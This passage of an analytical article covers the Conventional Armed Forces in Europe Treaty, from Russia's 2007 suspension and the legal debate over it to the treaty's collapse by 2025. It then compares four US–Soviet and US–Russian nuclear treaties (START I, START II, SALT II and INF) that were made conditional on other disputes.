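| The parties negotiate terms for new members and modernise the Adapted Treaty further | Talks from 1 July 2008 | These talks would follow its entry into force or provisional application |

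Ratification alone would not have satisfied this list. It would have allowed the Baltic states to join and the Central European states to lower their ceilings, but Russia would still have lacked the compensation it wanted for NATO's enlargement and the freedom it wanted on the flanks. Antonov described the aim as "an adaptation of the adapted CFE Treaty". Under the timetable, the Baltic states would also accede three months before the ratification deadline, when the only treaty in force might still be the original CFE Treaty, which had no procedure for admitting them.

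The demand about "substantial combat forces" referred to NATO's 1997 promise not to station such forces permanently in its new member states. Russia objected to American plans for facilities in Bulgaria and Romania, expecting 5,000 troops in each country. Fried said the facilities were for training, with small rotating units and very few permanent staff. The two sides had never defined "substantial", so neither could prove the other wrong.

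NATO offered its own text, printed in *CFE Extraordinary Conference concludes* (2007). Under it, the parties would intensify their efforts to fulfil "all remaining commitments" reflected in the Final Act, take no step that might damage the Adapted Treaty's prospects, and review progress at another conference that autumn. The draft set no date for ratification. It also did not list the remaining commitments, so it did not provide the explanation Russia had requested in March.

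According to NATO, twenty-five of the thirty parties supported the proposals. Twenty-two of the parties were NATO members, so three of the eight others must have joined them. Georgia and Moldova restated the condition in separate declarations. Belarus shared Russia's concerns and suggested applying the Adapted Treaty provisionally. The conference needed consensus to adopt a final document and ended without adopting one. Antonov complained that his delegation had received only "fine, polite, elegant lip service".

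Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO Holds Firmly at Extraordinary CFE Conference with Russia* concluded that Russia had ended up isolated and had realised that "the Kremlin's bluff had been called". But within a month Putin showed that he was not bluffing by ordering the suspension of Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty.

### The decree and its six grounds

Soon after the conference, Russia refused inspections by NATO states for a few days. On 13 July Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty, and Russia notified the other parties the next day. The suspension would take effect after 150 days, on 12 December.

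The Kremlin published six "exceptional circumstances" to justify the decree, which Opinio Juris' *Russian Treaty Lawyers Work Lots of Overtime* (2007) lists:

- Six former Warsaw Pact countries had joined NATO without formally changing groups under the treaty.
- NATO's enlargement had taken its members over the treaty's limits and made them an exclusive group.
- The United States planned to deploy forces in Bulgaria and Romania.
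- Some parties had not kept their political promise to ratify the Adapted Treaty early.
- The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had not adjusted their territorial ceilings.
- The Baltic states were outside the treaty, so any country could station forces there without limit.

Only one of the six reasons Russia gave for the suspension was NATO members' failure to ratify the Adapted Treaty, although the treaty would have remedied several of the others. Russia did not list the planned American missile interceptors in Poland as a reason, and its officials denied that these had anything to do with the suspension.

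Both houses of parliament approved the suspension unanimously in November, while American diplomats were offering Russia a plan for ratification and withdrawal to proceed in parallel. Putin signed the law on 29 November.

### Was the suspension lawful?

Article XIX of the 1990 Treaty allows a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No article mentions suspension. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty" or with the consent of all the parties. Russia did not have that consent, so it had to argue that the right to withdraw included a right to suspend.

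Russia justified the suspension in a July 2008 note, recorded in the Dutch government's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* entry. It relied on a general principle of law that the greater includes the lesser. It argued that a state that may end its obligations permanently may also suspend them, on the same grounds and by the same procedure.

Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, had already examined this argument. In its favour, suspension does less damage than withdrawal, because a suspended state can resume its obligations at any time, while a state that has withdrawn must consent to the treaty again. Against it, the Vienna Convention covers withdrawal and suspension under a treaty's terms in separate articles, so its drafters apparently did not regard the two rights as interchangeable.

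The convention also allows suspension on grounds outside the treaty's text, including another party's material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. Hollis notes that international courts rarely accept such claims. Material breach would have been particularly hard to show, because the NATO states did not break any article of the 1990 Treaty by failing to ratify a different agreement. Russia did not use these grounds in its 2008 note.

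Russia's claim that the events of 2007 were "extraordinary" was almost impossible to dispute, because Article XIX leaves that decision to the state concerned. A few years earlier, the United States had used an identical test to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Opinio Juris suggested that this was why Washington at first expressed only "disappointment" at Russia's decree.

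The United States took a firmer position when the suspension took effect. The Dutch record lists objections from six NATO members: Britain, Romania, the United States, Turkey, Canada and the Czech Republic. The United States wrote that the treaty did not permit suspension, that customary law did not justify it in these circumstances, and that Russia's obligations "continue in force". Britain reserved the right to treat the suspension as "an unlawful, material breach".

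The objectors have the better reading of the two texts, but later practice complicates their position. After Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023, most NATO members suspended it themselves. The United States and many others relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Vienna Convention expressly accepts as a reason for suspension. But Denmark, Germany and Iceland also cited extraordinary events and gave 150 days' notice, much as the withdrawal clause requires. None of the three was among the objectors of 2007 and 2008. No court or panel had the authority to settle the question, so each state acted on its own view.

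Russian law may help explain why Putin suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing. Hollis points out that the president could suspend a treaty by decree in urgent cases, provided he sent parliament a bill at once, but could not terminate one this way. This explains how quickly he acted better than why he chose suspension, because parliament voted unanimously to suspend and would probably have approved withdrawal too. Suspension also let Russia remain a party while it pressed its demands. In December, Russia called suspension "a means" to restore arms control in Europe and said that Putin could reverse it by his own decision.

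### What stopped on 12 December 2007

At midnight Moscow time, Russia stopped reporting on its forces to the other parties, receiving their inspectors and sending its own. It also declared that the treaty's limits, including those on the flanks, no longer bound it. It said it had no plans for a massive build-up or a concentration of forces on its borders, but that its future force levels would depend partly on the restraint of others. That month it circulated a summary of its equipment holdings as a goodwill gesture, but the other parties could no longer send inspectors to check such figures.

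It was also unclear whether Russia could lawfully exceed its old limits. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, states must not obstruct the resumption of a suspended treaty, and a large build-up might have done so. Hollis found that lawyers had hardly explored what this rule requires.

The dispute also gave Azerbaijan, which was in conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, an excuse to rearm. Azerbaijan had exceeded its quota of 220 tanks by 41 in 2006, and the excess later rose to 99. According to Lachowski, it used Russia's planned suspension as a pretext to claim that circumstances beyond its control applied, and hinted that it would raise its quotas. Armenia warned of a "domino effect".

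NATO's members continued to observe the treaty for the time being. In early 2008 some of them tested the suspension by requesting inspections in Russia, and Russia refused every request. By April no other party had suspended the treaty, not even Belarus.

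## Attempts to break the deadlock and the end of the treaty, 2007–2025

In autumn 2007, the United States proposed a compromise, the parallel actions package, under which NATO states would work on ratifying the Adapted Treaty while Russia carried out its withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova. The allies had until then expected Russia to finish withdrawing before they ratified. According to NATO, diplomats discussed the package in Vienna and at informal meetings in Bad Saarow, Paris and Madrid, and ministers returned to it on 7 December. Russia's suspension of the 1990 Treaty still took effect five days later. The allies decided not to respond in kind for the moment, and said they would send Russia their annual military data that week as usual.

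### The parallel actions package

NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE* of 28 March 2008 sets out the package in two stages. The first would begin when NATO and Russia agreed on the package, and the second when the Adapted Treaty entered into force.

| Stage | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| On agreement | NATO states | "Move forward on ratification" |
| On agreement, in parallel | Russia | Take "specific, agreed steps" to resolve the issues over its forces and facilities in Moldova and Georgia |
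| On agreement | NATO and Russia | Urge all parties to make a political commitment to observe the Adapted Treaty's ceilings until it entered into force |
| On agreement | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia | Repeat publicly that they would ask to join as soon as the Adapted Treaty was in force, and be open to discussing terms with any party, including Russia |
| On agreement | NATO and Russia | Define "substantial combat forces" |
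| After entry into force | NATO states, with Russia and the other parties | Review how the Adapted Treaty was working, and consider changing the ceilings "where possible" |

The ratification offer relaxed the order of steps that Fried had proposed in June 2007, because NATO members' parliaments could now start work on ratification while Russian soldiers were still at Gudauta and in Transnistria. Russia would also get the agreed list of commitments it had asked for that March.

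But the allies promised only to move forward on ratification and gave no date by which any parliament would vote. They also said ratification would be consistent with their 2006 position, so an ally could still have withheld final approval until the last Russian soldier left. Georgia and Moldova could also have blocked the Adapted Treaty by refusing to ratify it.

Russia had wanted the Baltic states to accept limits by March 2008. Under the package, the Baltic states could discuss terms with Russia early on but could apply to join only after all thirty parties had ratified. NATO proposed no figures for their ceilings. Russia's demands for lower NATO limits and an end to its own flank limits were left for the later review. NATO offered no concession on the flanks before that review, and in the same statement it praised the flank limits as part of a treaty that had proven "essential" to military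 cooperation.

The early commitment to the new ceilings came closest to meeting a Russian demand, since Russia had asked for the Adapted Treaty to apply provisionally. It would have required little of the NATO states, which were already well below the ceilings, but Russia would have had to accept its flank limits again.

### Russia's answer and the Georgian war

Russia neither accepted the package nor rejected it outright. On 8 December 2008, Foreign Ministry spokesman Nesterenko said it needed "serious further elaboration" (*Russian Foreign Minister Spokesperson on NATO and the CFE Treaty*, 2008). He said it listed concrete steps for Russia in exchange for "rather abstract promises" to consider Russian concerns at some indefinite time. He also complained that NATO had not answered the additional proposals Russia had made in recent months and was using arms control to impose solutions to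 "entirely different matters", such as the frozen conflicts in the former Soviet Union.

The complaint about abstract promises is fair about the review, since "consider" was NATO's own word. It is less fair about the rest of the package, because the allies had offered to start on ratification, the Baltic terms and the definition of combat forces as soon as Russia agreed. But the allies could not offer as much certainty as Russia, because the Russian government could order its troops home, while allied governments could only ask their parliaments to ratify.

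By the time Nesterenko spoke, the war of August 2008 had made the package much harder to carry out, because Russia now recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. The war also interrupted the talks, and Nesterenko blamed NATO for the loss of four months. He expected another Russian-American meeting within days, but Graef writes that consideration of how to bring the Adapted Treaty into force stopped after the war.

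### The framework talks, 2010–2011

President Obama came to office in 2009 wanting better relations with Russia. In February 2010 his administration appointed a special envoy for conventional forces in Europe, as SIPRI recorded. Victoria Nuland, the diplomat who held the post, and her colleagues set aside ratification of the Adapted Treaty and tried to agree with Russia on a short framework of principles to guide negotiations on a new agreement.

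The NATO states presented a confidential draft in Vienna on 14 June 2010. It built on the Adapted Treaty and proposed reciprocal transparency and verification, mutual limits, and a renewed commitment to host-state consent, according to *Conventional arms control and military confidence building* (Lachowski 2011). The allies hoped to approve the framework by November and have all parties implementing the 1990 Treaty again by the end of the year. Thirty-six states would take part: the thirty parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty, which by then included Albania and Croatia.

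Russia welcomed the proposal within weeks as a way to end the standstill, but sent more than a dozen questions about it, including some about the flanks and the withdrawal of Russian forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia and the United States later each wrote a draft, and many Western delegations called the Russian one constructive. The negotiators stopped using the abbreviation CFE, apparently so that disputes over the old treaty would not hold up a new one.

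NATO was now asking for less on host-state consent than it had before. Russia had to reaffirm that foreign forces need the host's agreement, a rule it had already accepted by ratifying the Adapted Treaty in 2004, but it did not have to withdraw from Georgia or Moldova before negotiations began. The American version of the consent rule may have been broader than the treaty's, which covers only treaty-limited equipment. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, told RFE/RL that the host country had a "sovereign right to say yes or no to foreign troops".

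Russia refused because of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* reports that Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's envoy to NATO, argued in November 2011 that accepting the principle of host-nation consent in an international treaty would imply that Russia no longer recognised the two territories and accepted Georgia's old borders. The article dismisses this as an excuse, but Pifer also said that the talks had broken down over how to handle Georgia. Because the other parties still regarded Georgia as the host, they could have cited a Russian signature as an admission that Russia's bases in the two territories were unlawful.

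Russia also refused to resume implementing the 1990 Treaty while the talks continued. Collina's *CFE Treaty Talks Stall* cites current and former officials who said that both concessions needed new instructions from senior Russian leaders, and that the treaty was not a high enough priority for them. In April 2011 US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told Lavrov that Russia also had to be willing to talk to its neighbours about its forces in disputed territories.

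Other disputes also slowed the talks. In 2010 diplomats in Vienna thought they could make little headway until there was progress on New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, then awaiting ratification. According to Lachowski, the talks became linked to a disagreement over American missile defences in early 2011.

The meetings stopped in May 2011. Nuland left in June to become the State Department's spokesperson, and by the end of the summer nobody had replaced her. On 1 July Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian arms control official, warned that "we may passively watch the European arms control system die". His American counterpart, Gottemoeller, was more hopeful. In September she said in *Russia and the West* (Gottemoeller, 2011) that the past year had brought considerable progress in narrowing differences, and that the allies would return to the table when they had a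 signal that more progress was possible.

### The allies stop sending data

After Russia suspended the treaty, the NATO states kept sending it detailed military data each year but received only summaries in return. The Russian summary for January 2011 left out the southern part of its flank area, which included the North Caucasus. On 22 November 2011, about three weeks before the next exchange, Nuland announced in her new job that the United States would stop sending Russia its annual data and notifications and would no longer accept Russian inspections. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*, the United States would still observe the treaty's numerical limits and meet all its obligations to the other parties.

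The other NATO parties took similar steps, as did Georgia and Moldova. The United States later called these steps lawful countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach an obligation but that a state may take to bring another state back into compliance. The allies also intended to tell Russia voluntarily about any significant changes in their forces in Europe.

NATO said the decisions were fully reversible if Russia returned to full implementation. Eurasia Daily Monitor objected that the decisions addressed the missing data and inspections but not the Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, so Russia could regain the data without withdrawing any of them. But the United States considered the presence of those troops a violation of the 1990 Treaty, so it could have argued that full implementation required their withdrawal.

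Britain told the Dutch government in its notice that it hoped stopping the data would encourage Russia to meet its obligations again, but Russia did not. Russia may have felt the loss less because it could still inspect NATO forces under the Vienna Document, a separate set of OSCE transparency measures that does not limit weapons. In 2010 Russia had carried out a third of all inspections under that document, more than any other country.

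### Russia's exit and NATO's suspension

Russia continued to attend the Joint Consultative Group, the body in Vienna where the parties discussed compliance, until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. Earlier in 2015 Ukraine had stopped implementing the treaty towards Russia, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). The other parties, including Russia's closest ally, Belarus, still exchanged data and inspected one another.

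That cooperation began to break down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March 2023 Poland announced that it would stop applying parts of the treaty to Belarus, which it accused of joining in the aggression (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, 2023). That October, Belarus suspended the treaty in its relations with Poland and the Czech Republic.

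Putin began the legal process of leaving the treaty on 10 May 2023, and both houses of parliament approved it that month. Russia gave the required 150 days' notice on 9 June, and its withdrawal took effect on 7 November. In its note to the Dutch government, recorded under *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, it gave three main reasons:

- New members had joined NATO without a corresponding change in the treaty's groups, and older members had stationed equipment on their territory.
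- NATO's members had broken their Istanbul promises to speed up ratification and to adjust their territorial ceilings.
- Some parties had acted against the treaty's aims, in particular by transferring conventional weapons. Graef presumes that this meant transfers to Ukraine.

Russia called Finland's accession to NATO, and Sweden's pending accession, the "last straw". It still cited NATO's refusal to ratify, but that refusal was more than twenty years old and cannot explain why Russia left in 2023. The Adapted Treaty would have helped with Russia's complaint about Finland, because Finland could have asked to join it.

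A US official told Rosa Hernández that Russia's decision would "change nothing on the ground", since Russia had not been implementing the treaty since 2007. But NATO's response removed the limits on its own members. On the day Russia left, NATO announced that members that were parties to the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary", saying it would be "unsustainable" for them to observe the treaty while Russia did not. They had been doing this for almost sixteen years, so the invasion of Ukraine probably mattered more to them than Russia's formal exit. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, justified the suspension by saying it would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises that no longer applied to Russia (quoted in Cook and Morris, 2023, *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*).

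The allies suspended the treaty on different dates. The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023 and the German one on 8 April 2024. Spain was the last to notify the Dutch government, on 1 July 2024, with three months' notice. The allies also differed about the treaty's future. Turkey wrote that Europe still needed its principles, including the flank limits, while Poland said it might eventually leave it.

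### Who still has obligations

Twenty-nine of the thirty parties still belong to the 1990 Treaty, but most of them have suspended it.

| Party | Position in the Dutch record, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Withdrew on 7 November 2023 |
| The 22 NATO parties | All suspended; notices sent between November 2023 and July 2024 |
| Georgia | Suspended; notice of 22 November 2023 |
| Moldova | Suspended; notice of 4 June 2024 |
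| Belarus | Suspended towards all parties; notice of 12 June 2024 |
| Kazakhstan | Suspended; notice of 2 December 2025 |
| Ukraine | No notice of suspension |
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | No notice of suspension |

President Tokayev of Kazakhstan signed the decree suspending the treaty on 17 November 2025, according to TASS's *Kazakhstan halts participation in CFE Treaty*. Kazakhstan gave the Dutch government no reason. Its notice is the latest change in the official log of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

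Ukraine's position is less clear. *Ukraine Withdraws From CFE Arms Treaty Amid Shift in Defense Strategy* (Frolova, 2025) dates the Foreign Ministry's announcement to 28 July 2025. Despite that title, the ministry announced a suspension, not a withdrawal. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Process to Exit CFE Treaty*, the ministry said it had begun the process as part of an effort to lift legal restrictions on Ukraine's defence. Earlier that month, Ukraine's parliament had voted to suspend the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Ukraine had effectively stopped implementing the 1990 Treaty in February 2022, but without a notice to the Dutch government, its formal obligations apparently continue.

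Armenia and Azerbaijan are the only parties that have neither suspended the treaty nor announced that they will. Twenty-six others have suspended it, so it can now operate among three states at most: Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Azerbaijan was already exceeding its tank limit by almost 60 per cent in 2010. Of the four states that ratified the Adapted Treaty, Russia has left the original treaty, Belarus and Kazakhstan have suspended it, and Ukraine has said it is doing so.

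Some of the treaty's practices continue voluntarily. The German Federal Foreign Office said in December 2025 that Germany intended to keep to its national ceilings and was prepared to continue some inspections with interested European countries. Germany and several other allies say they could apply the treaty again if Russia changed its conduct. Russia now has its own condition for talks with the West on conventional weapons. Yulia Zhdanova, the head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, told the Russian state news agency Sputnik on 5 December 2026 that such talks were unworkable unless they addressed the root causes of Europe's security crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026)).

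## Four nuclear treaties tied to other disputes

Washington and Moscow have tied several nuclear arms treaties to other disputes, with different results. START I took effect after Ukraine met Russia's condition. START II never took effect because the US Senate did not approve the agreements Russia had named as a condition. The Senate set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and never voted on it, but both sides largely kept to its limits for years. Gorbachev dropped his condition for the INF Treaty, and he and Reagan signed it within ten months.

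### START I: Ukraine's nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991, agreeing to cut their long-range nuclear arsenals by about a third. The Soviet Union then had about 12,000 warheads, with 65.6 per cent in Russia and the rest in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024), an account by the Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its weapons in four countries.

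In May 1992 the four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon that made each of the four a party to START I. In Article V of the protocol, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. Each also sent a legally binding letter promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on its territory, according to a US government analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists.

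Russia's parliament ratified START I on 4 November 1992, but decreed that Russia would exchange instruments of ratification with the United States only after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT and agreed with Russia on how to carry out START I. The treaty could not enter into force until that exchange. The decree appears in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government bulletin of translations.

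The condition covered some of the same warheads as the treaty. If Ukraine had kept its share, Russia would have been reducing its arsenal next to a new nuclear power. The United States wanted Ukraine to disarm too. When the US Senate approved START I in October 1992, it declared that the Ukrainian president's letter was as valid as the treaty, according to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal.

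Ukraine could meet the condition by a parliamentary vote to join the NPT, and nobody could dispute afterwards whether it had joined. But President Leonid Kravchuk said in November 1992 that Ukraine needed something in return: compensation for the missiles, help dismantling them and security guarantees from all the nuclear powers. Belarus joined the NPT in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, which left Ukraine as the only holdout.

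In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START I with conditions, in a resolution of the Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993). The resolution rejected Article V, declared the warheads Ukrainian state property, and committed Ukraine to eliminating only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads. Ukraine would not exchange instruments of ratification until it had security guarantees, aid and compensation. The resolution also said that START I's entry into force would open the way to a decision on the NPT. Russia was waiting for Ukraine to join the NPT before START I took effect, so each country was waiting for the other to act first. In a protest circulated by the United Nations, Russia called the resolution "an outrageous violation" of international agreements.

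Ukrainian officials said they needed $2.8 billion, but the Clinton administration was offering $175 million, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The United States offered Ukraine only the protection it gave any state without nuclear weapons, and Russia had not dropped its claims to Ukrainian territory.

The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents broke the deadlock in January 1994 with a joint statement on disarmament, compensation and security. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT, received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and exchanged instruments of ratification with the other START I parties. Because these steps happened on the same day, no party had to act first and trust the others to follow. The three powers promised not to attack Ukraine except in self-defence or in accordance with the UN Charter. They would not give it a NATO-style guarantee,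 partly because they did not want to seem to yield to nuclear blackmail, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*.

START I took effect about two years after Russia ratified it. The delay probably did little harm to disarmament, because Yeltsin had told two American senators in November 1992 that Russia was already dismantling warheads. By the end of 1996 no Soviet warheads remained in Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. The greater harm came later, to Ukraine, which had given up its leverage in exchange for assurances that Russia broke when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

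### START II: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads. It would also have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which were the core of Russia's nuclear force. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, but the Duma kept putting off its vote. According to the Arms Control Association, two of the postponements followed American air strikes, on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999.

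The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131. The ratification law, included in FAS's *START II* (2000), tied the treaty to missile defence in two ways. Under Article 9, Russia would exchange instruments of ratification only after the United States had ratified a 1997 protocol to START II and four agreements of the same date on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Those four agreements settled which former Soviet republics belonged to the ABM Treaty and distinguished defences against long-range missiles, which it limited, from defences against shorter-range missiles. Under Article 2, Russia could also withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

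Missile defence was closely related to START II, because a country with fewer missiles can retaliate with fewer after an attack, and a modest defence might stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002) records that Russia called the ABM Treaty the "cornerstone of strategic stability".

The condition was also clear, since it listed the agreements by name. But Clinton could not meet it without 67 votes in the Senate, and two days before the Duma voted, Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000) called rejection there "all but certain". In *Working Together for a Safer World*, Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov presented the package to American readers as "our invitation", but the Duma must have known that the Senate would probably decline it. The condition may have been necessary to get START II through the Duma at all.

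The Senate had itself used an unrelated treaty to secure its vote on one of these agreements. One of the fourteen conditions it attached to the 1997 flank agreement required Clinton to submit for a vote any agreement on who had succeeded the Soviet Union in the ABM Treaty. In a message released by the White House (1997), Clinton objected that this was "substantively unrelated" to the flanks, but he agreed to do it. Three years later Russia made START II depend on the same Senate vote.

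The vote never took place. George W. Bush, who became president in 2001, wanted to build missile defences, and he took the United States out of the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that there were no longer "any prerequisites" for START II to enter into force, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Russia also said it no longer felt bound to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement "more symbolic than substantive", because START II had been unlikely to take effect ever since the Duma tied it to the ABM Treaty.

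Bush and Putin had signed a replacement three weeks earlier. It set lower warhead limits but did not ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads, so the condition contributed to the loss of that ban.

It is harder to say how long START II would have lasted without Article 9. The Senate would still have had to approve the 1997 protocol, which extended the deadline for the reductions to the end of 2007. If it had, the treaty might have taken effect in 2000 or 2001, but Russia could still have left under Article 2 once the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. The condition also failed to protect the ABM Treaty, since Bush evidently did not think that saving START II was worth staying in it.

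### SALT II: the invasion of Afghanistan

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles.

Some senators wanted to make approval of SALT II depend on Soviet behaviour elsewhere, which the Carter administration opposed. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its debate. His press secretary said the invasion had made considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time", according to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980). Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the administration had now "embraced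 linkage in a lavish way".

Carter never told the Soviet Union what it would have to do to revive the treaty. In *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, he said he would keep ratification under review "as circumstances change". The Soviet government could have withdrawn its troops from Afghanistan, but it had no promise that Carter would then ask for a vote or win one. The invasion also had little to do with missile launchers, although it affected how far senators trusted the Soviet Union.

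Carter may have been thinking more about Senate votes than about imposing a condition on the Soviet Union. Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, summarised what he and other senior officials decided on 2 January. They would leave SALT II on the Senate's calendar and say publicly that it was important "irrespective of the tone of our relationship with the Soviet Union". They would also continue talks on chemical and radiological weapons because these were in America's interest. If they had wanted to punish the Soviet Union by withholding arms control, they would probably have stopped those talks too.

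*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) supports this reading. A White House official told Mohr that seeking 67 votes was "just not practical", and informal polls of undecided senators had shown even before the invasion that the treaty might fail. Reagan later went further, saying it had been "clearly headed for defeat", but he had campaigned against SALT II and was explaining why he would stop observing it, so his account is less reliable than the polls. The invasion removed whatever chance of approval remained in 1980, but the treaty might well have failed anyway.

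The SALT II limits lasted much longer than the effort to ratify the treaty. In 1980 Carter said that the United States would observe SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan adopted much the same policy in 1982. In 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, which kept the United States within the limits when it launched a new one.

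Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither needed the inspections that a treaty in force could provide. The limits were also loose at first. Reagan complained that SALT II let each side have 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, when in 1979 the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. By 1986 the Soviet Union was within a few launchers of the limit, so continuing to observe it would have required some restraint.

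By then Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of violations, including deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, and encrypting data from missile tests. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT II (Reagan, *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*). That November a B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles landed at a base in Texas and put the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,320 (Los Angeles Times, *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*). The Soviet Union was still retiring old missiles under the SALT agreements in 1987, according to FAS.

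The two governments kept to SALT II's main numerical limits for almost a year longer than the treaty would have required, since it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The arrangement's weakness was that either president could end it with an announcement.

### The INF Treaty: American missile defence

Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986 with an agreement on intermediate-range missiles (INF) nearly complete. They could agree to remove all such missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev would accept this only as part of a package that also covered strategic arms and missile defence. He wanted to limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space.

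Gorbachev asked that neither side withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years, down from an earlier Soviet demand for 15 to 20. The Americans offered five years, and five more if both sides eliminated all their ballistic missiles by the end of the ten years. PIR Center (2024) explains that the Soviet Union could not accept this, because the United States would have kept its bombers and the Soviet Union had no air bases near America. Gorbachev also wanted SDI research confined to laboratories. The two sides disagreed about what that meant, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze later pointed out that the ABM Treaty mentioned neither "research" nor "laboratory".

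Reagan had the authority to accept these limits but was unwilling to. *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), which he signed afterwards, said the Soviet package focused on "killing" SDI. Missile defence was clearly connected to strategic arms, but less so to missiles based in Europe. The two leaders had also agreed in 1985 to seek a separate INF agreement, so Reagan could argue that Gorbachev had added the condition later.

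The Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how Gorbachev came to stop negotiating everything as one package. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and said that the package made progress impossible. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to untie it. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics, saying that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that the Soviet Union needed a major initiative if it wanted any agreement before Reagan left office. He also argued that a new offer would reduce the damage to the Soviet Union's image in Europe when it resumed nuclear tests the next day.

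The Politburo agreed on 26 February to take missiles in Europe out of the package, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. According to the text in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987), the Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty on these missiles "without delay". It said Americans had repeatedly promised that such a treaty would be easy to reach if the Soviet Union separated the issue, and called this "a good opportunity to prove it by deeds". Reagan said on 3 March that the change removed "a serious obstacle" (Reagan Library, 1987).

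Besides dropping the condition, Gorbachev agreed to destroy 239 modern SS-23 missiles, which by Soviet figures had too short a range to be covered, and accepted more intrusive inspections than the Americans had expected. But in October he delayed a summit over missile defence again, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Star Wars' Sticking Point Delays U.S.-Soviet Summit*. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

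Gorbachev gave up the condition without getting any limit on SDI, but the Soviet military supported the INF Treaty for its own sake, because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. He had also hoped to sign a treaty on strategic arms in 1988, and in the February announcement he kept those talks tied to space weapons. They went more slowly, and in October 1987 the two sides were still arguing over how long to stay in the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union did not drop the tie until 1989, and START I followed in 1991. The same governments finished the INF Treaty first, after separating it from missile defence, but strategic arms were also a harder subject, so the tie explains only part of the difference.

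### Comparing the four cases

These four cases were chosen to illustrate how conditions work and cannot prove a rule. All four involve Washington and Moscow, and the state of relations between them may have mattered more than the design of any condition. Relations had collapsed by early 1980, were improving in 1987, and were cooperative in 1994.

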